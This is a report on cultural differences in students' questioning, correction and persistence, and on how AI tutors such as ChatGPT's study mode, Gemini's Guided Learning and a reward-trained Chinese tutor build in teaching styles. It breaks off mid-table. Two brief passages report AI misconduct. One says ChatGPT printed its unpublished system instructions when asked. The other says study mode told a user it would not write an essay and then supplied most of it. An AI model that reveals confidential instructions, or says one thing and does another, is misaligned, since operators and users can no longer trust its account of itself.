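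Pair work removes both the teacher and the audience, so it doesn't show which kept the students quiet. Jackson's findings suggest that both matter. Her students were reluctant to disagree with a professor but more willing to challenge each other, which points to respect for the teacher. They were also more willing to challenge each other in a small group than in front of the whole class, which points to the effect of an audience. In a survey of 354 first-year students in Taiwan, more than half mentioned fear of losing face by making mistakes.

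Students may also ask few questions because they aren't used to asking them. One Japanese student in the United States told a researcher that her high school had had no academic discussion, and that in her new class she could not tell whether a question was "appropriate". She may have had nothing against questions but never learned how to ask one in public. Another study followed 60 Korean students through eight weeks in English-speaking countries, and their willingness to speak English rose significantly. Eight weeks is a short time for values to change, so new habits may explain the rise, but the students' practice in English may also explain it.

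Shao and Gao conclude that East Asian students "are not culturally conditioned to be silent and passive". They still accept that culture may play a part, because earlier schooling shapes what students do and some studies find a stronger pressure to maintain face in Asian classrooms. It is therefore slightly misleading to treat culture and situation as alternative explanations. Classmates who laugh at mistakes are part of a student's situation, but whether they laugh depends on shared expectations.

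The same fears are common elsewhere. In *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026), Gray and Hobbs, who work at a British university, cite a review of 55 studies in which low confidence and fear of judgement repeatedly predicted that students would avoid asking for help. They also cite evidence that confident students ask for help more but benefit from it least.

The effect of class size is hard to predict. If a teacher with 60 students spent an entire 45-minute lesson answering questions, each student would get 45 seconds. Gray and Hobbs report that large classes can discourage students from asking questions. But according to *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (2026), students in large classes may feel more anonymous, which lowers the social risk of asking.

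Evidence about how exam pressure affects students' questions is only indirect. Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026), in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, studied Chinese students preparing for the Zhongkao, the exam taken at the end of junior high school. Under time pressure, students resisted a tutor that made them answer questions before it gave a solution. One wanted to see the answer first and then decide whether to spend more of her evening on the problem. Exams can evidently make students less willing to discuss a problem, but a worried student might also ask more questions. Without a comparison between similar classes with and without a major exam, nobody can say which effect is larger.

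### When students may contradict a teacher

Disagreeing with a teacher is harder than asking a question, because it implies that the teacher may be wrong. Several scholarly traditions deal with this by expecting students to raise objections.

In *havruta*, the paired study of traditional Jewish education, two students read aloud from the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and argument, and challenge each other's interpretations. The Talmud includes a story about what makes a good partner (Bava Metzia 84a). After Rabbi Yohanan's study partner Resh Lakish died, Yohanan's colleagues sent a replacement who, much like a sycophantic chatbot, found a source to support everything Yohanan said. Yohanan was miserable. He complained that Resh Lakish used to raise 24 objections to each statement, and that answering them made the law clearer.

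The tradition is more careful about correcting teachers. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, wrote that a student who sees his teacher breaking the law should remind the teacher that he had taught otherwise. The student still objects, but appeals to the teacher's own authority. The physics student could similarly ask her teacher whether his rule about heavier balls depends on air resistance, which he had taught the class about.

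Medieval Islamic colleges trained law students in *munazara*, or formal disputation, and the scholar al-Samarqandi wrote an influential guide to its rules around 1300. One person defended a claim. The other could reject a premise, show that the same argument would also prove something false, or argue for the opposite conclusion. Students could permanently disagree with their masters. Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani, the best-known students of the jurist Abu Hanifa, differed from him on many points, and the legal school named after him preserved their opinions beside his.

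The *Nyaya Sutras*, a founding text of Indian logic, distinguishes discussion that aims at truth from debate that aims at victory, and lists a person's teacher among the suitable partners for discussion. Tibetan Buddhist monasteries inherited much of this logic and still train monks through regular debate, in which one monk defends a position and another attacks it.

These practices belonged to trained scholars, nearly all men, who had often memorized a great deal before they argued about it. Like the sayings of Confucius, they are weak evidence about ordinary schools today. But they are good evidence that respect for teachers and open disagreement can coexist. The format gives someone the task of objecting, so an objection is not an insult. An AI tutor could do the same by telling a student that one step in an argument is wrong and asking her to find it.

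### Asking a machine

A private AI tutor removes several obstacles to asking questions. No classmates are listening, and a student who struggles to speak a second language can take her time over a sentence or write in her first language. If these obstacles kept her quiet in class, she may ask the tutor questions she would not ask her teacher.

Fear of embarrassment seems to keep some students from asking questions. One of the Chinese students whom Feng and colleagues interviewed avoided asking teachers because she was afraid of being mocked for "a dumb question", and another valued escaping "the awkwardness of raising your hand in class", though only four students took part. Gray and Hobbs built a chatbot that answered British computing students from their own course materials, and students described it as a useful first place to go before approaching a lecturer. In *Bridging LMS and generative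 AI* (2025), about 74% of the students surveyed agreed that AI tools reduce reluctance to ask questions in class, but their opinion doesn't show how many more questions anyone asked.

A larger Chinese survey, *AI feedback-seeking and learning engagement in art education* (Hu and Li, 2026), covered 315 students who had used AI in their art studies. Those who feared negative evaluation more were also more inclined to avoid asking people for help, and those who avoided asking people asked AI for more feedback. A student whose fear was one standard deviation higher scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on asking AI. This fits the idea that embarrassment leads students to ask AI instead of people, but the survey did not observe any student making that switch, and it excluded students who had never used AI for art.

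An American experiment, reported in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), isolated the effect of believing that a tutor is a machine. The researchers gave 27 computing students two tutoring sessions by text, one supposedly with a human and the other with an AI, but the same person secretly played both tutors. Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human". One of them had not wanted to overwhelm a person with questions and felt freer to send the AI several messages at once. However, 14 students said they behaved the same way with both, and the survey ratings did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Some students also found the pressure useful because it made them try harder. The "human" was a stranger who would not be grading them, so the experiment may understate how awkward it is for students to ask their own teacher questions.

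Qi and Zhao (2026), in *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, compared 15,000 opening messages to chatbots with 15,000 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of public question-and-answer forums, matched for length and reading difficulty. People writing to chatbots mostly left out hedges such as "maybe" and courtesies such as "sorry", but they also admitted confusion less often than forum users did. They tended to write "explain this" without saying they did not understand it. The comparison is rough, because the forums' rules push people to describe what they have tried and the chatbot users were not necessarily students. If students do write this way, a tutor will get more questions but fewer clues about what has gone wrong, so it will have to ask for the student's reasoning.

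Convenience may matter more than embarrassment. When students in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) compared an AI tutor with human teaching assistants in their own words, 25 mentioned that it was always available and eight mentioned lower social barriers. Of the 226 who gave a comparative rating, 138 thought the AI was worse at clearing up confusion. In *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning* (2026), students could practise an interview with either a teacher or a chatbot. Students who chose the chatbot said in six answers that it was less stressful, but in others they said they were curious or wanted to help develop it.

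Asking a machine can also be embarrassing. Seven of the 17 students interviewed for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) described shame or stigma about using AI. The relief a tutor offers may therefore depend on whether anyone else can see the conversation. A school that lets teachers read the transcripts might bring back some of the fear the tutor removed.

There is fairly good evidence that some students in China, Britain and the United States find it less embarrassing to ask a machine than a person. The evidence on how many more questions they ask as a result is weak, because most of the studies rely on students' own reports. None of the studies compares countries using the same measure, so it is unknown whether the effect is larger where students ask fewer questions in class.

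If students stay quiet mainly out of embarrassment, an AI tutor can help without changing anyone's norms. A student can stay silent in class, as her teacher and classmates expect, and ask the tutor 40 questions at home that evening. The tutor helps less if she has never learned what a good question sounds like, or if she is used to learning by watching. It may not help at all if she thinks anyone who teaches, human or not, should decide what she needs to know.

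Asking questions privately could also make students more or less likely to ask them in class. International students in *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) used AI to rehearse or check things before they spoke to people. A student interviewed for *Undergraduate nursing students' attitudes and needs* feared that classmates would laugh at a wrong answer, and felt more confident about speaking in class after organizing their thoughts with AI. Qi and Zhao worry instead that students who always avoid conversations that frighten them will never discover that they can bear them, though the two did not follow anyone over time to find out. When a student takes a question to a tutor instead of the class, classmates don't hear the answer, and the teacher may not find out that the lesson was confusing.

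## How do cultures differ in giving and taking criticism?

A tutor may have to tell a student that her answer is wrong. The best-known account of how people soften such messages is Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987). It distinguishes positive face, the wish for other people's approval, from negative face, the wish to act without other people imposing. A correction threatens both because it finds fault with the student's work and tells her to do it again.

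### One sum, four corrections

Suppose a student writes that 48 + 27 = 65. She has added the units correctly but forgotten to carry the 1. Brown and Levinson's theory distinguishes four ways of telling her, ranging from a blunt correction to a hint.

| Strategy | What a tutor might write |
|---|---|
| Bald: no softening | "That's wrong. 48 + 27 is 75." |
| Positive politeness: approval and common ground | "Your units are right, so we're nearly there. Let's add the 1 we carried, and we get 75." |
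| Negative politeness: hedges and apologies | "Sorry to interrupt, but I think you may have left out the 1. Could the answer be 75?" |
| Off record: a hint | "It's easy to lose the 1 when 8 and 7 make 15." |

Only the hint omits both the right answer and the fact that hers is wrong. If she misses the point, she will go on believing the answer is 65, so hinting raises a question about honesty as well as manners. In a classroom, a pause or a raised eyebrow would help her understand, but in a chat window she has only the words.

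An off-record hint looks like Socratic guidance, but it leaves out the criticism as well as the answer, so that nobody has to acknowledge the mistake. A Socratic tutor can still point out the error plainly, for example by writing "65 isn't right. What happened to the 1?"

Brown and Levinson also proposed a formula for how much softening a speaker will use:

weight of the threat = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the power that the listener has over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in their culture. A heavier threat calls for a strategy further down the table. Brown and Levinson offered no way to measure the three terms, but the formula helps explain why the physics student can't correct her teacher the way he corrects her. When he corrects her about falling balls, P is low and he can be blunt. When she corrects him, the distance is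 the same but P is high, so she needs much softer wording. A tutor that bluntly tells her the truth hasn't yet shown her how to say it in class.

### The objection about the individual

The main objection to the theory is that it assumes a Western idea of the individual. Brown and Levinson imagine a speaker who works out which wording will protect personal wants. The linguist Sachiko Ide argued in 1989 that politeness in Japanese depends heavily on showing that one knows one's place in relation to the listener, even when nothing threatens anyone's face. A tutor writing in Japanese has to choose between a plain and a polite verb ending even to state that the total is 75.

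The objection draws support from *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991), which contrasts an independent idea of the self, as separate from other people, with an interdependent one, in which relationships are part of who a person is. The paper illustrates the contrast with the American saying "the squeaky wheel gets the grease" and the Japanese saying "the nail that stands out gets pounded down."

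Face can also belong to more than one person. Hwang's *Moral face and social face* reviews research in which college students felt that they "have face" most when they did well academically, while retirees felt it most when their children were upright and successful. Criticism of a student's work may therefore affect her parents' standing too, but if face depends on results, hiding her mistakes protects it only until the exam.

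The objection weakens the theory's predictions more than it weakens the table. A Japanese speaker can still state an error outright or only hint at it. The polite verb ending shows respect for the listener without making it any less clear that 65 is wrong. Face is also not unique to Asia. American teachers protect it with some care, and *Face and Stereotyped Notions About Chinese Face Behavior* criticizes the Western tendency to explain much of Chinese society by it.

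### Mistakes in front of the class

For *Teachers' responses to student mistakes in Chinese and U.S. mathematics classrooms*, Schleppenbach and colleagues (2007) filmed 44 elementary school lessons on place value or fractions and interviewed the teachers. Chinese and American students made mistakes about equally often. The American teachers made more statements about the mistakes, while the Chinese teachers asked more follow-up questions. These findings are some of the best evidence against the common belief that East Asian teachers avoid exposing mistakes because students would lose face.

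According to Eriksson, Lindvall and colleagues (2020), in *Cultural Variation in the Effectiveness of Feedback on Students’ Mistakes*, the American teachers also tended to ask students to judge the answer, while the Chinese teachers asked them to correct or explain it. If a student wrote 48 + 27 = 65, the American question would be roughly "Is that right?" and the Chinese question "How did you get the 6?", which keeps the class on the mistake for longer.

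The lessons covered two topics and involved young children, and the counts do not measure how embarrassed anyone felt. Many of the silent East Asian students in earlier research were older and had to speak English. A seven-year-old who makes an arithmetic mistake in her own language probably has less to fear. Still, the lessons are hard to reconcile with a general rule against exposing mistakes.

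American teachers may have more reason than Chinese or Japanese teachers to avoid student errors. Stigler and Hiebert, who analysed video of 231 eighth-grade mathematics lessons in Germany, Japan and the United States, described a traditional American view that practice should be nearly free of errors and that confusion means students have not mastered earlier material. Eriksson and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that Americans often see a mistake as a failure that makes the student look silly, while people in China and Japan see it as a sign of what the student still needs to learn.

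Western countries also differ from each other. Rossella Santagata compared 30 eighth-grade mathematics lessons in Italy with 30 in the United States. The American teachers tended to play mistakes down, while the Italian teachers more often stressed them, for example by openly showing disappointment. Heinze's *Mistake-Handling Activities in the Mathematics Classroom* (2005) compares Santagata's counts with those from German and Swiss lessons.

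| Country | Public mistakes per lesson | Private mistakes per lesson | Share handled privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10.7 | 0.3 | 3% |
| United States | 4.6 | 3.2 | 41% |
| Switzerland | 3.5 | 1.6 | 31% |
| Germany | 4.7 | no data | no data |

Italian classes spent 82% of the lesson working as a whole class, against 61% in the United States, but this explains only part of the gap in public mistakes. For the same amount of whole-class time, Italian classes still had about 70% more. Nearly half of these mistakes came when a student had to solve a problem at the blackboard. *Teacher Candidates’ Reflections on Responding to Errors* explains that Santagata linked the difference to beliefs about whether learning is public and collective or private, and about whether discussing a mistake publicly damages self-esteem. Power distance would hardly have predicted the difference, since Italy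 scores 50 and the United States 40.

Students' views of which mistakes are acceptable also depend on the material. Heinze asked 85 German students when mistakes were permitted, and 39 mentioned new content. Asked when mistakes were forbidden, 28 mentioned basic knowledge. A student may therefore be much more embarrassed by a correction to her addition than by one to her calculus.

An AI tutor's corrections are usually private, which is closer to American practice than to Italian.

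### What students do after they fail

Steven Heine and colleagues published the best-known experiments on culture and persistence in 2001, with Japanese and North American students. Heine and Raineri repeated one of them in Chile and described the full procedure in *Self-Improving Motivations and Collectivism* (2009).

Students took what they thought was a creativity test. They saw three words, such as "sleep", "fantasy" and "day", and had to find a word that linked them ("dream"). Some students received an easy version and others a hard one. They marked their own answers out of the experimenter's sight and looked up their rank in a fake table of other students' results. The table placed most students with the easy version well above average and most with the hard version well below. A computer then appeared to crash. The experimenter went for help, leaving behind more word problems and a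 tracing puzzle that the students were free to ignore, and timed them from another room for up to 20 minutes.

The Japanese students spent longer on the word problems after failure than after success. If the feedback had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur in fewer than 1 in 500 experiments. The American students spent longer after success, but a gap at least as large as theirs would occur by chance in about 1 in 10 experiments. The result is strong evidence that failure made the Japanese students persist longer, but only weak evidence that it made the Americans give up sooner.

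The 60 Chilean students fit neither pattern. They spent about the same time on the word problems after failure (134 seconds) as after success (129 seconds), but much longer on the tracing puzzle after success (539 seconds against 246). Heine and Raineri interpret this as a motive for self-improvement like that of the Japanese, because students who had mastered one task moved on to another. But the averages add up to 668 seconds of work after success and 380 after failure, so failure may instead have discouraged them.

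Shu and Lam, in *Is it Always Good to Provide Positive Feedback to Students?*, ran a similar experiment in Hong Kong with 56 Chinese and 55 mostly North American students. The students searched a grid for a sequence of symbols and learned that they had done either better than 70% of their peers or worse than 60%. They could then work on a second grid for as long as they liked.

| Students | Time after success | Time after failure | Score after success | Score after failure |
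|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 739 seconds | 772 seconds | 37.7 | 41.2 |
| Western | 782 seconds | 646 seconds | 41.8 | 38.5 |

The scores, which Shu and Lam adjusted for performance on the first grid, clearly show the expected reversal. But most of the change in the times came from the Western students, while in the 2001 experiment the Japanese students showed the clearer effect. The groups were also not perfectly matched. The Western students had been in Hong Kong for three months on average and were paid, while the Chinese students earned course credit.

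These experiments make it fairly likely that some East Asian students respond to failure with more effort than some North American students do. They are weaker evidence about criticism, because the students received a rank and nobody expressed disapproval. Students who persist also don't necessarily learn more. *Learning from failure* (2024), a set of six experiments with 1,306 people, replicated the finding that feedback about failure makes people tune out and learn less.

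Students may also persist for different reasons. O'Donnell, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Is Difficulty Mostly About Impossibility?*, found that Americans associate difficulty more with low odds of success than with a task's importance, a tendency that is not universal. A student who takes difficulty as a sign that a problem is worth doing has a reason to continue after getting it wrong. But *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* discusses Chinese students who kept working for little gain and offers two explanations, a Confucian ideal of perfecting oneself and a school system dominated by competitive exams.

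Students who persist after failing may still be hurt by the failure. *The Mediating Role of Self-Exertion on the Effects of Effort* cites studies that link academic failure among hard-working Asian students to shame, loss of face, anxiety and depression. A tutor that saw a student carry on after a harsh correction could wrongly conclude that it did no harm.

Gentle feedback can also do harm. *The impact of teacher feedback on students’ decisions* describes research in which instructors consoled failing students by telling them that not everyone is a "math person", which made them less motivated to learn math. Plain information about performance may sometimes be enough. In *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children’s Failure Attribution*, Chinese children who were told only that they had done well improved as much after a later failure as children praised for effort.

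### Correction and achievement in 49 countries

Eriksson and colleagues used a 2015 international assessment of mathematics and science to look for effects of teachers' corrections in ordinary schools. Fourth and eighth graders rated how much they agreed with the statement "My teacher tells me how to do better when I make a mistake." For each country, the researchers estimated whether classes that agreed more also scored higher, after adjusting for factors such as books at home, the teacher's experience and how favorably students rated the teacher in other ways.

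The association was close to zero on average, but positive in some countries and negative in others. It tended to be more positive in countries where power distance was higher (a correlation of 0.52) and where more people considered religion important (0.54). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that students who accept a teacher's authority also accept the teacher's criticism.

The results for individual countries complicate this explanation. The adjusted estimates average about 0.45 in Malaysia and −0.33 in neighboring Singapore, although both have high power distance. The average is also negative in South Korea (−0.19), Hong Kong (−0.15), Taiwan (−0.09), Japan (−0.04) and the United States (−0.22). If East Asian students generally thrived on correction, the East Asian averages should be positive.

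These numbers are all weak evidence. They depend on one statement, which describes helpful advice more than criticism, and 93% of fourth graders agreed with it. Without the adjustments, the American and South Korean averages are both close to zero. Teachers may also correct weaker classes more, which would make correction look harmful even if it isn't.

### Asking how one is doing

A student who wants to know how well she is doing may have to ask, and asking can affect her standing. *The Impact of Culture on Feedback-Seeking Behavior* (Sully de Luque and Sommer, 2000) is about employees, but its analysis applies to students too. Seeking feedback takes effort, and the person asking may lose face or misread the reply. People can ask directly, ask indirectly by disguising the question or going through someone else, or watch how others react to them.

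Sully de Luque and Sommer predict that the risk of losing face by seeking feedback matters more where people convey much of their meaning through context instead of words. They also expect that where status matters more, all the drawbacks of seeking feedback will seem greater, and people will turn to their peers instead of their superiors. They treat these as separate features of a culture, which can combine with others. For example, someone who dislikes uncertainty may badly want feedback but still not dare to ask the boss.

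These predictions come from earlier research, and few people have tested them. Brutus and Cabrera note in *The Influence of Personal Values on Feedback-Seeking Behaviors* that most research on the subject comes from the United States. Cubrich, Elicker and colleagues add in *Contextual feedback seeking* that few studies have examined the role of cultural values.

In *The Silent Chinese*, Hwang, Ang and Francesco (2002) surveyed 503 management students in Singapore about seeking feedback inside and outside class. They focused on being *kiasu* (Hokkien for "afraid to lose"), which they trace to the Chinese concept of face. A *kiasu* student may work harder to get ahead, or may try to stop others from getting ahead of her. Concern about standing could therefore make a student avoid feedback or seek it, perhaps after class, where her rivals won't hear it.

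A much larger survey, *The use of help-seeking by Chinese secondary school students*, casts doubt on face as the main obstacle. It covered 23,563 students in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and losing face was the least important of their reasons for not seeking help. They worried more about disturbing other people. The differences between the three places were very small. Students may not like to admit that they care about face. Taiwanese students did report a fear of losing face when they made mistakes in English in front of a class, but asking for help with schoolwork is less public.

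Students who would rather watch than ask cannot see how an AI tutor responds to other students. The tutor can make up for this by giving feedback without being asked.

### Three separate settings

Deference to teachers, indirectness and tolerance of criticism are separate dimensions. A single "respectful" setting for countries with high power distance would combine them by making the tutor support the teacher's authority, hint at mistakes instead of naming them, and criticize less. The Russian teachers whom Robin Alexander watched had firm authority, but they examined children's mistakes openly and at length. American teachers work in a society with fairly low power distance, yet they tended to soften mistakes more than Italian teachers did. The Japanese students in Heine's experiment worked harder after failure, but this does not mean they would have liked a blunt teacher.

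If each of the three dimensions can be only high or low, there are eight combinations. A single switch that moves all three together offers two of them.

Neither setting of the switch would suit a student who trusts her teacher's method, wants plain corrections and works harder after a poor result. The tutor could write to her, "65 is wrong. Go back to your teacher's method and check the 1." Another student might argue freely with her teacher but lose heart when told flatly that she has failed. The tutor could tell her, "Your units are right, but the total isn't 65. How would you like to check the tens?"

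## Which ideas of good teaching are built into today's AI tutors?

When a student opens a chatbot to study, a company has already decided how the chatbot will question, praise and correct her. OpenAI wrote its decisions for ChatGPT's study mode into a page of system instructions, which turn ideas about learning into rules for the chatbot.

### OpenAI's study mode

OpenAI launched study mode in July 2025 as an option that students can turn on in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company wrote study mode's instructions with teachers, scientists and teaching experts, and designed it with college students in mind. OpenAI wanted a tutor that encourages active participation, manages cognitive load (how much students have to hold in mind at once), makes students more aware of their own thinking, fosters curiosity, and gives supportive feedback they can act on.

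OpenAI did not publish the instructions, but ChatGPT would print them on request. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, asked in several ways, got the same text each time, and posted it under the username simonw (2025). Under these instructions, the model must find out the student's goals and level, build on what she already knows, and use questions, hints and small steps so that she works out the answer herself. It should sometimes ask her to teach it, so that the session feels "like a conversation, not a lecture", and it should correct mistakes "charitably".

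The strictest rules limit when the tutor can give answers. If a student brings a math or logic problem, the tutor must not solve it in its first reply. It has to take her through the problem, asking one question at each step and waiting for her response. In a practice quiz, she gets two tries before the tutor reveals the answer.

These rules suit a student who is willing to show a teacher her half-formed ideas and doesn't mind a teacher who pretends to be the pupil. They also reflect the American school system in a small way, since the tutor aims its explanations at a 10th grader (about 15 years old) if the student doesn't give her level.

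The model doesn't always follow the rules. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) describes an educator's trial. When the tester deliberately wrote 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, study mode caught the error and worked through the steps. When asked for help with an essay on social media, it responded that it wouldn't write the paper, but then supplied a list of arguments, a thesis statement with three blanks, and finally a rewritten opening paragraph. OpenAI had warned at launch that behavior would be inconsistent. It planned to train study mode's behavior into its main models once it had learned what worked, which could make the teaching style harder for outsiders to inspect.

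Indian students preparing for very difficult exams tested study mode extensively before its launch, according to MultiLingual, a language-industry publication, which also reported that study mode supports 11 Indian languages. A newspaper report carried by Magzter adds that OpenAI used some questions and study materials from competitive exams, such as the entrance test for the Indian Institutes of Technology. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to do this, since India has more students on ChatGPT than any other country, according to Storyboard18's *Half of ChatGPT users in India are students under 24, says OpenAI* (2025).

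The testing seems to have affected study mode's content and language more than how it teaches. MultiLingual credits the Indian students with improving the scaffolding too, but the instructions Willison obtained on launch day don't mention any country. A month later, OpenAI's head of education told Rajan (2025), in *OpenAI Unveils Learning Accelerator in India*, that study mode already gave high-quality answers on the Indian curriculum. She said progress on local languages and "local teaching" would come over time.

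Some Indian students ask ChatGPT for direct explanation, which is a different kind of teaching from the one study mode offers. OpenAI's *Top chats from college students in India* includes a request to teach everything important for an exam and another to explain a concept from a beginner's perspective. OpenAI picked the examples, though, and American students may well ask for the same things.

A student who dislikes the questions can switch study mode off with one click in the middle of a conversation. Pleading for the answer while the mode is on shouldn't work, because the model's instructions require it to follow the mode's rules whatever she says. Using the mode is therefore her choice, and a student who only wants to finish her homework may never turn it on.

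Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed anyone it believes to be under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT, which its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes as a way to help them learn and think critically. Its *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* puts ChatGPT's total users at 1.2 billion, in many countries, so this kind of default can reach more students than any national curriculum.

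### Google's study buddy

Google released Guided Learning, a similar option in its Gemini chatbot, eight days after study mode, and relied more on training the model itself to teach. Heymans (2025) explains in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that Google formed a team of AI experts, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in 2022 and found, with outside specialists, that better prompts were not enough. The company therefore trained LearnLM, a family of models tuned for teaching, and later built those models' abilities into Gemini.

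LearnLM's training includes examples of teaching, but Lee and colleagues note that it treats good teaching as following instructions, so that developers can specify the behavior they want. In principle, the same model could be a strict lecturer in one product and a Socratic guide in another.

*How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* (Meares, 2025) reports that Google's system instructions for Guided Learning tell the model to lead a student to a homework answer instead of providing it. Given a complex math problem, the model goes through the relevant concepts and then works towards the result with the student. Google consulted educators, student testers and raters with a background in pedagogy. Students said they would engage with a friendly partner, so Google made the tutor a patient "study buddy" that uses everyday language and emoji.

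Heymans states the underlying belief that learning is "an active, constructive process". On this view, a student builds her own understanding and cannot simply receive it from someone else. The buddy persona adds a view about authority by presenting the tutor as the student's equal. A student who sees learning as becoming more like a good teacher, as Jin Li's account of Confucian learning suggests, may find it strange to learn from an equal.

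Guided Learning is also optional. Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* describes a toggle in the box where students type, and McKay's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* notes that they can easily switch back to direct answers. Google's largest audience, like OpenAI's, is far from California, where both companies are based. India leads the world in daily use of Gemini for learning, according to Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning*.

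### A Chinese platform that answers first

Dr. Curious, a science platform for children aged 8 to 12 in 14 Chinese schools, works in the opposite order. A child types a question in everyday Chinese, the AI answers, and the child can then ask more. *Beyond Direct Answering* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs of 10,512 questions but only 1,172 records of follow-ups, so most children apparently stopped at the first answer.

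| Tutor | What it does when a student asks for the answer | How she can get a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Study mode | Asks one question at each step and does not solve a math problem in its first reply | Switch the mode off |
| Guided Learning | Goes through the concepts, then works towards the result with her | Switch the mode off |
| Dr. Curious | Answers, then takes follow-up questions | She already has it |

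Dr. Curious answers first, but this is weak evidence of a Chinese preference for receiving knowledge from an authority, because the ordinary chatbot in Lee and colleagues' American course did the same. Wang and colleagues, who work mainly in Shanghai, regard answering first as a failure and set out to train it away. Researchers in Beijing have collected thousands of dialogues from a Socratic tutoring platform for middle school science.

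### Rewarding a model for asking

Wang and colleagues' method is a detailed example of how developers can train a view of learning into a model. They start with the question of why the sky is blue, arguing that a child gains lasting understanding, rather than just a fact, when a tutor leads them to discover the answer instead of telling them.

They first filtered the logs down to 8,911 science questions and chose 134 popular ones that had led to sustained discussion. From these they built 797 example dialogues, about half from real conversations and half synthetic. They then trained a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate the examples.

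The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and a score tells it which attempts to repeat. The model wrote eight replies to the same message from a child, and a formula scored each one. Training then made the replies that beat the group's average more likely. The formula was:

reward = α × depth + β × engagement − γ × directness

Depth is based on Bloom's taxonomy, an American classification of thinking that runs from remembering (1) to creating (6). A second model assigns a level to the child's question and to the tutor's reply, and depth is the difference between the two levels divided by 5. Engagement, scored from 0 to 1, measures surface features, such as analogies and rhetorical questions, that tended to precede follow-up questions in the logs. Directness is the share of the topic's key scientific terms that the tutor reveals, not counting terms the child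 has just used.

Suppose a child asks why plants need sunlight, and the judge puts the question at level 2. One reply explains photosynthesis, also at level 2, so its depth is 0. Its engagement is 0.2, and it uses three of the four key terms, so its directness is 0.75. Another reply asks the child to imagine a plant that spends a week in the dark and to predict what happens. If the judge puts that at level 4, its depth is (4 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.4. Its engagement is 0.8 and its directness is 0. These scores are invented, but the weights (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) are the ones Wang and colleagues used for the full reward:

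- explanation: 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.75 = −0.07
- question: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.48

Training would therefore push the model towards asking questions. The formula doesn't measure whether a reply is correct or clear, or whether any child understood it. It is based on the assumptions that a tutor teaches better by raising the level of thinking than by supplying the idea, and that an interested child replies. A child who reads an explanation and thinks it over in silence, as Confucius's student Yan Hui did, asks no follow-up question for the formula to count.

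The test is based on the same assumptions. Each tutor discussed 30 new questions with a model that played the child. A dialogue succeeded only if the simulated child stated the target concept and the tutor used none of the key terms, so a tutor that explained photosynthesis perfectly would fail.

| Model | Successful dialogues | Dialogues in which the tutor gave away a key term |
|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen model without Socratic training | 0% | 96.7% |
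| Small Qwen model with Socratic instructions | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Small model after imitating the examples | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| The same, then trained with the full reward | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| The same, then trained without the directness penalty | 63.3% | 13.3% |

Oddly, the tutor gave away fewer terms when training did not penalize it for giving them away. Wang and colleagues think the penalty discouraged all scientific vocabulary, including words the tutor needed for good hints. The gap between the last two rows is only six dialogues out of 30, so it could easily be smaller in a larger test. The overall rise from 30% to 63.3% is better evidence that training can change a tutor's manner more than instructions do. No real children took part, so the rise isn't evidence that anyone learned more.

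### Who decides what good tutoring is

Developers need someone to judge their tutor, and the judge's idea of good teaching tends to end up in the product. Google's *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini* reports that educators and experts in pedagogy preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to its competitors. Google also reported that the model came first on all five of the learning principles that guide its educational products, so the company graded the model by the ideas it had used to build it. The qualities that counted include explanations at the right level, effective hints, interactive guidance and active engagement, according to Google's *LearnLM outperformed other AI models in a recent technical study*. A superb lecturer would score well on explanations but poorly on interactive guidance and active engagement.

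Public tests of AI tutors often reward a similar approach. Zhang, Ross and colleagues point out in *When Help is Unhelpful* that MathTutorBench's scoring model learned to score replies that scaffold above replies that give the answer, and that MRBench penalizes tutors for revealing it. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people with teaching experience compared human and AI tutors blind on engagement, empathy, scaffolding and conciseness. They rated the AI higher on all four, and 80% of them preferred it more often for empathy. These criteria are reasonable, but a school that values rigor or seriousness might have chosen others.

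GuideEval, a test from Beijing Normal University, has a more detailed scoring system. In *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) edited some of the students' lines in real dialogues to compare how a tutor responds to right and wrong answers at the same point in a dialogue. The 5,177 test items cover students who are right, wrong, confused or confident that they understand. GPT-4o-mini does the scoring and agreed with human annotators on 89% to 97% of the items they checked.

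A tutor gets 1 point for stating outright whether the student is right, 0.5 for only implying it, and 0 for getting it wrong. It gets another point for moving a successful student on, or for explaining differently to one who is struggling. For its questions, it gets 0 points if it asks none, 1 for asking the student to recall a fact, 2 for asking them to carry out a procedure, and 3 for asking a question that calls for reasoning.

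This scoring system favors particular ways of responding to students. If a student writes that 48 + 27 = 65, the flat reply "That's wrong" gets full marks for judging her answer, while a hint that it's easy to forget to carry the 1 gets at most half marks. A clear explanation that doesn't end in a question gets no marks for questioning.

| Model (company) | Judging right answers (0–1) | Judging wrong answers (0–1) | Depth of questions after right answers (0–3) |
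|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.95 | 0.48 | 2.14 |
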